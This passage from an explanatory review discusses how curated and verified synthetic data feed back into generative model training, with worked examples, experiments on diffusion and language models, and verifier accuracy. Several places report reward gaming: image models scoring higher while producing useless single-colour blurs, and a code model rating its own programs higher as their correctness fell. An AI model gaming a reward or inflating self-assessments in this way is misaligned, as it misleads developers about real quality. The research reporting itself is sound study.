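The arithmetic is right, but retraining would not reach this equilibrium. Each pass through both models multiplies deviations from it by about 0.78 in one direction and −1.64 in another (the eigenvalues of the image model's rule). The second kind of deviation changes sign and grows by 64 per cent on every pass, so after ten passes it is about 140 times as large. The formula still gives an answer because it solves for the equilibrium whether or not the loop converges to it. Similarly, 1/(1 − r) gives the sum 1 + r + r² + … when r is 0.5, but at r = 2 it gives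 −1 even though the sum grows without limit.

A small change repairs the example. Keep the same two directions, but multiply deviations by b in the first and −b in the second, with b below 1. The image model's rule becomes b · (−x + y, x + y)/√2, and the loop now converges. The long-run change in the text model's reward per unit of curation is

(1 − √2 · b) / (1 − b²).

| Strength of the coupling, b | Change in the text model's reward |
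|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 |
| 0.3 | +0.63 |
| 0.5 | +0.39 |
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.44 |

The reversal is therefore real, and at b = 0.9 it is larger than in the original example. It happens because the curated push raises the text model's first number and lowers its second, and each change lowers the image model's first number. The images therefore lose 1.27 units of the first quality for each unit the text gains, and the text model then copies the images.

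A developer who tested the text model after only one round would miss the harm and conclude that the curation had worked. If the two models update in turn, with the text model first, the text model's reward is 1 unit above its starting level after the first round, 0.27 below it after the second, and 0.54 above it after the third. It stays below its starting level only from the sixth round on.

The repaired example still doesn't meet the strict sufficient condition in the paper's convergence theorem. For linear pairs of this kind, that condition allows at most one-sixteenth of a deviation to return after passing through both models. The echoes can then turn the original push by less than 4 degrees, compared with up to 64 degrees at b = 0.9. Under the theorem's condition, a reversal would require curated data almost at right angles to the reward. Strong reversals occur in loops that converge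 but that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Gaussian models

The researchers tested the formula on a larger version of the example, with 24 parameters per model and no human data. In each round, the second model rotated and shrank the first model's parameters, and the first model copied the result and added a shift from curated data. This system did converge, because every round shrank the parameters.

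With a curated share of 40 per cent, the push was toward a higher reward for both models at every strength of coupling. When the coupling was weak (0.2 on a scale up to 1), slightly raising the first model's curated share improved both rewards. When it was strong (0.9), the first model's reward still rose, but the second model's fell. The formula correctly predicted the direction of these changes. The experiment therefore confirms a reversal of cross-influence at these settings, whereas the text-and-image example is about self-influence.

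### Warm and cool images

The CIFAR-10 experiment used two diffusion models. One model's simulated curators rewarded warm colours (red, orange and yellow), and the other's rewarded cool colours (cyan and blue). The reward depended mainly on how much of the image had strong colours of the preferred kind, with a small bonus for matching the overall colour statistics of real photographs.

Both models started from 25,000 real images. In each round, each model trained on 4,000 real images and 4,000 curated ones. For comparison, the researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's training set, which raised its curated share from 50 to 60 per cent. They did this in six settings that differed only in the borrowed fractions. The table shows four of them.

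| Warm model's borrowed fraction | Cool model's borrowed fraction | Warm model's reward after the addition | Cool model's reward after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Rose | Fell |
| 20% | 30% | Rose | Images became much less cool |
| More than 30% | Relatively small | Fell | Rose |
| 70% | 80% | Little change | Little change |

The warm model gained from the extra curation in all four settings where it borrowed at most 30 per cent. When it borrowed 20 per cent, it gained more if the cool model relied on it more, because the cool model then passed back fewer images of the wrong kind.

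The third row shows the reversal. The researchers say the warm model's curated data included so many images from the cool model that the extra data no longer pushed it toward warm colours. This is closer to the café model with a borrowed fraction of 60 per cent than to the text-and-image example, where the curated data pointed in the right direction. It could also explain why the cool model's reward rose, since a warm model that produces cooler images passes them on to the cool model.

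In the last row, the two tastes largely cancelled out. The colours swung back and forth in early rounds, but the models ended up producing images with tones close to those of real photographs. Both rewards were low, but a low reward here does not mean bad images. In two of the settings with less mutual borrowing, many images became blurry patches of almost a single colour, with no recognisable subject. The reward favours such images, so a model can score higher while becoming useless as an image generator.

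The comparison can't separate the effect of more curation from that of less human data, because the addition changed both shares. It does show that the convergence condition is stricter than necessary. The proof requires 75 per cent human data, but the models' parameters and rewards had settled by round 54 with only 40 to 50 per cent.

### Summarising and paraphrasing

The language experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. One learned to summarise long news articles in a single sentence, and the other to paraphrase short texts. The rewards were simple formulas. The summariser, for instance, scored well when its summary was about 12 tokens long and included the article's most frequent words without copying its phrases.

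Each model trained only on data from the other, so the summariser trained on short texts and the paraphraser on long articles. Each model's scores on its own reward hardly changed for its own task but improved when it was tested on the other's kind of text.

The researchers call this preference domain mismatch. Training changed the models, but mostly on inputs that their usual tests didn't include. An image model that learns to draw flowers in another model's colours would likewise show no change on a test without flowers. The researchers warn against treating such data as safe just because a narrow test shows no effect. The experiment didn't compare different amounts of curation, so it provides no evidence that curation backfires in language models.

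### From two models to a shared web

The researchers describe their experiments as stress tests and existence proofs. One clear reversal is enough to refute the idea that more curation always improves a model. How often reversals happen on the web depends on how much models train on one another's outputs and how strongly their curators disagree.

Preferences for warm and cool colours are direct opposites, but most real preferences overlap. Curators of different image generators probably all prefer sharp pictures to blurred ones, and where curators agree, training on the other model's curated outputs would reinforce a developer's own curation. Some preferences do conflict, and the paper mentions helpfulness and harmlessness in chatbots, short and detailed answers, and news organisations that frame the same event for audiences with different politics.

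Often, too, only one model trains on the other's outputs. The paper's examples include Alpaca, which its developers fine-tuned on data from another language model. Such a student model can inherit a taste its developer doesn't want, as in the café table. But unless the student's outputs enter the teacher's training data, there are no echoes, and a reversal like the one in the text-and-image example can't occur.

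The researchers analysed only two models, but expect the same effects in larger groups, possibly stronger because larger groups have more indirect paths between models. More models could also weaken the effects. If many developers trained on the same pool of web data, their models would become nearly identical, and the pool would behave like a single model whose curators have competing tastes. In the café, one developer's extra tea orders would then make tea slightly more common in everyone's model, and could not make it rarer. A strong reversal needs models that borrow heavily from each other but remain different enough to pull in opposite directions.

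*When and How Human Curation Backfires* suggests that developers look for early signs of a reversal by changing the curated share slightly and measuring how the models respond. If a reversal looks likely, they could add human data or reduce the amount of curated data they borrow. The researchers acknowledge that the matrices in their formula are hard to estimate accurately for large models. A developer would also have to know how competitors' models respond to its own model's outputs, which it usually can't test.

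## Selecting for correctness instead of taste

Some outputs can be judged without relying on taste. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a sum is right or wrong. In the equations for curation, a perfect check is a reward that gives every correct output the same top score. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues then predicts that wrong outputs disappear and correct ones keep their original proportions relative to one another. Real checks are sometimes wrong, though, and many test only part of what makes an output good.

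### Publishing what is typical or what meets a standard

Riis compares two ways for simple text generators to publish into a corpus they share. Each generator learns from the corpus and predicts the next token from a short window. In descriptive publication, the generators publish whatever is typical of the corpus. In normative publication, they first score or check their text against a standard, as a mathematician checks a proof.

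Suppose the corpus repeats the pattern 0011 forever, and a generator predicts each token from only the one before it. After either token, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the generator's output is equivalent to coin flips. The strings 000, 010, 101 and 111 never occur in the original, but they make up half of the three-token strings it produces. Publishing the generator's typical outputs therefore replaces the pattern with coin flips. If a checker accepts only three-token strings that fit the pattern, the published corpus keeps it, even though the generator can't represent it.

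Riis proves that under descriptive publication, a corpus is at equilibrium only if the short window captures all its structure. Under normative publication, a corpus can be at equilibrium and still have deeper structure that the window doesn't capture. Riis measures this depth as the KL divergence from the corpus to the text that short-window generators trained on it would write. In the example, each of the four original strings has probability 1/4 in the corpus and 1/8 in the generator's output, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

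The divergence is at most L · log₂ s bits, where s is the number of different tokens and L is the number of tokens in each string beyond the generator's window, because each extra token can carry at most log₂ s bits that the window doesn't capture. In the example, s = 2 and L = 1, so the limit is 1 bit, which the divergence reaches. The guarantee of deeper structure applies only if the standard requires something that a short window can't produce.

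Riis ran both kinds of publication for 40 rounds, with five different tokens, a window of three and strings of five. The divergence fell below 0.00001 bits under descriptive publication and settled at 2.57 bits under normative publication, about 55 per cent of the limit of 4.64. (A title on the figure gives 0.109 for the normative run, but the appendix confirms 2.57.)

The experiment is weak evidence for filtering, because the normative run didn't filter the generators' output. Instead, 80 per cent of each round's text was reference data, taken from a fixed set of random strings. Both runs also started from text written by a three-token generator, so the descriptive run had little deeper structure to lose. A real filter has to find structure in the generators' output, which is harder for longer patterns. Half of random three-token strings of 0s and 1s fit the repeating pattern 0011, but only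 one in 262,144 twenty-token strings does.

Riis also filtered English text. A generator with a three-word window learned from about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then wrote 120,000 words a round for ten rounds. The filter favoured words that would let the generator continue for at least five more steps without shortening its window. The text stayed viable longer than it did without the filter but became more repetitive, because the filter made the generator avoid rare word combinations. The filter tested only whether the text could continue, judged against the current corpus, so the run doesn't show how a fixed standard of quality would affect prose.

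### How accurate a verifier must be

A verifier is a person or program that accepts or rejects each output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) made an early case for using one in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices and had it propose 50 answers to each problem. At least one of the 50 was right 60 per cent of the time, but the answer the model rated most likely was right only 19 per cent of the time, so the model often produced a right answer but rated a wrong one higher.

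Their theory covers data with two possible labels. Suppose a fraction p of the generated labels are wrong, and the verifier accepts correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the accepted data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, the next model is perfectly accurate if the verifier accepts more correct labels than wrong ones. If most of the accepted labels are wrong, the model learns the opposite of every correct label. A verifier that accepts all correct labels and a quarter of the wrong ones therefore works as long as the generator is wrong less than 80 per cent of the time.

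In the eigenvalue task, a model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the generator, while a model trained on answers selected by a perfect verifier was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. Selection still helped when the verifier let through up to about half of the wrong answers.

A model that generates better outputs can still be a worse verifier. When Feng and colleagues used Llama-3 to select news summaries written by the older Llama-2, the result was about as good as random selection, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the generator's good outputs from its bad ones.

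In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on incorrect programs harms a model. They trained a model on 1,300 of its own programs and varied the share that passed all the tests. Before this training, the model solved about 20 per cent of new programming problems at the first attempt.

| Share of accepted programs that were correct | Gain on new problems, in percentage points |
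|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost proportional to the share of correct programs, with no threshold. This is probably because programs can fail in many different ways, whereas with only two labels, all wrong answers to a question are the same.

Performance hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues rejected three-quarters of the correct programs and filled the training set from the rest. Filling a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered performance by 1.6 points. This fits the formula, in which a verifier with ψ = 0 tolerates any error rate below 100 per cent, however many correct outputs it rejects. But in reinforcement learning, a wrongly rejected program counts against the model, which then learns to avoid correct code.

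### Where a verified loop ends

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds of verification in linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts any data point close enough to it. The paper proves that if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. This holds even with no human data after the first round.

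For example, suppose ideal recipes for a drink have 10 grams of sugar on average. The model's recipes form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and only the average changes from round to round. The verifier's estimate of the right amount is 11 grams. The table shows the model's average if it starts at 8 grams and each round has unlimited data.

| Verifier accepts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the end |
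|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 13 grams | 8 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 10 to 12 grams | 8 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 11 |

With the more lenient verifier, the model is almost exactly right after two rounds and then gets worse. A stricter verifier only makes the model reach the wrong answer sooner. Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the verifier is unbiased, the model converges to the truth. If the bias is small, the model improves at first, then levels off or declines. If the bias is large, the model ends up worse than it started.

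In a test on handwritten digits, the generator started from 500 real images, and in each of 40 rounds a verifier kept the 10 per cent of generated images that looked most real. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the Fréchet inception distance fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer real images stopped helping earlier or made the generator worse. The loop therefore still depended on human data, which reached the generator through the verifier's decisions.

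The number of samples also needs to grow in practice. In the mathematics experiments of *Spend Wisely* (2025), loops that trained on the same number of selected outputs each round improved and then declined, while loops that trained on growing numbers mostly kept improving.

A verifier can also be biased because it checks too little. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that reaches the correct answer, 45, after stating that 9 × 5 = 50. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and the next model learns from the faulty step. The paper's method recalculates every step before accepting a solution.

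### Code loops that improve and code loops that decline

Zhou and colleagues asked a programming model to write complete video games and retrained it on only those that started without errors. For types of game not in the training data, the share that started rose from 9 to 42 per cent after three rounds. In another experiment, with a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 games, one round of retraining did not improve the model.

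*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested four models with several filters over five rounds of retraining, and every run ended with a lower score than it started with. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on two sets of programming problems.

| Filter | Valid programs among those accepted | Solved on HumanEval+ | Solved on MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
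| Before the loop | – | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| None | 33.4% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Program must compile | 89.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Model rates its own programs | 32.0% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Song and colleagues conclude that a retraining loop needs a check from outside the model to stay stable. They prove that if a model comes to rate all its own outputs equally, its filter has no effect. In one case, the model's ratings of its programs rose while their correctness fell. But self-rating gave the best final result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, so the scores don't clearly show that outside checks work better. The outside checks were also weak. They tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive, but they didn't test whether it solved the problem.

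The training data may matter as much as the check, because a game can start without errors and still not be good. Zhou and colleagues started each round from the original base model and always included 111 reference games in the training data. Song and colleagues kept fine-tuning the latest model on its own accepted programs, so errors could build up over the rounds. Neither team varied the amount of reference data, so the experiments don't show how much a verified loop needs.

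### Many correct answers

Even a perfect filter makes a model's outputs less varied, because it removes the mistakes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) classes this loss of variety as successful learning and defines collapse as what happens when the model concentrates on fewer of the valid solutions.

Collapse in this sense can still happen. Drift can remove rare correct solutions. Verifiers may also reject unusual but correct outputs, as Yi and colleagues suspect theirs did with digits that were harder to generate. A filter can also favour easy problems because they supply more accepted solutions, much as the confidence reward on CIFAR-10 favoured the classes that were easiest to recognise. Yi and colleagues avoided this by keeping the same share of images for each digit. In the game experiment, the range of tasks widened instead, as the number of training tasks with working games rose from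 48 of 111 in the first round to 101 in the third.

The training method also affects how diverse the correct answers remain. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning whenever the answer is correct, and finds that it strengthens common correct solutions more than rare ones, so one solution eventually takes over. In the same analysis, GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, preserves the relative proportions of correct solutions but doesn't prevent them from drifting. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports the opposite ranking in an experiment on school mathematics problems, where GRPO made the answers less diverse and fine-tuning on filtered outputs did not.

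*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that 57 to 64 per cent of the diversity tuned language models lost on mathematics problems came from narrowing among correct answers, and the rest from removing wrong ones. Counting the different correct answers in a sample can hide this narrowing, because a more accurate model produces more correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) instead uses the probability that two correct answers differ, and finds that models with higher scores are not more diverse by this measure.

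### What later learners lose

Correctness filters also discard failed attempts. Riis distinguishes learning to reproduce a finished product, such as a proof, from learning the process of finding one. Filtering helps with reproducing the product because it removes dead ends. But someone learning to debug a program or search for a proof may need to see which approaches failed and why. Riis offers this as an interpretation of the theory and doesn't test it.

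An experiment in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) suggests that leaving the failures in would not help. The researchers trained a model on varied attempts at mathematics problems, all of which ended in wrong answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model did worse on all six benchmarks than one that had skipped the extra training. But it had learned to imitate the failed attempts as if they were good solutions, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from failures that are labeled or corrected.
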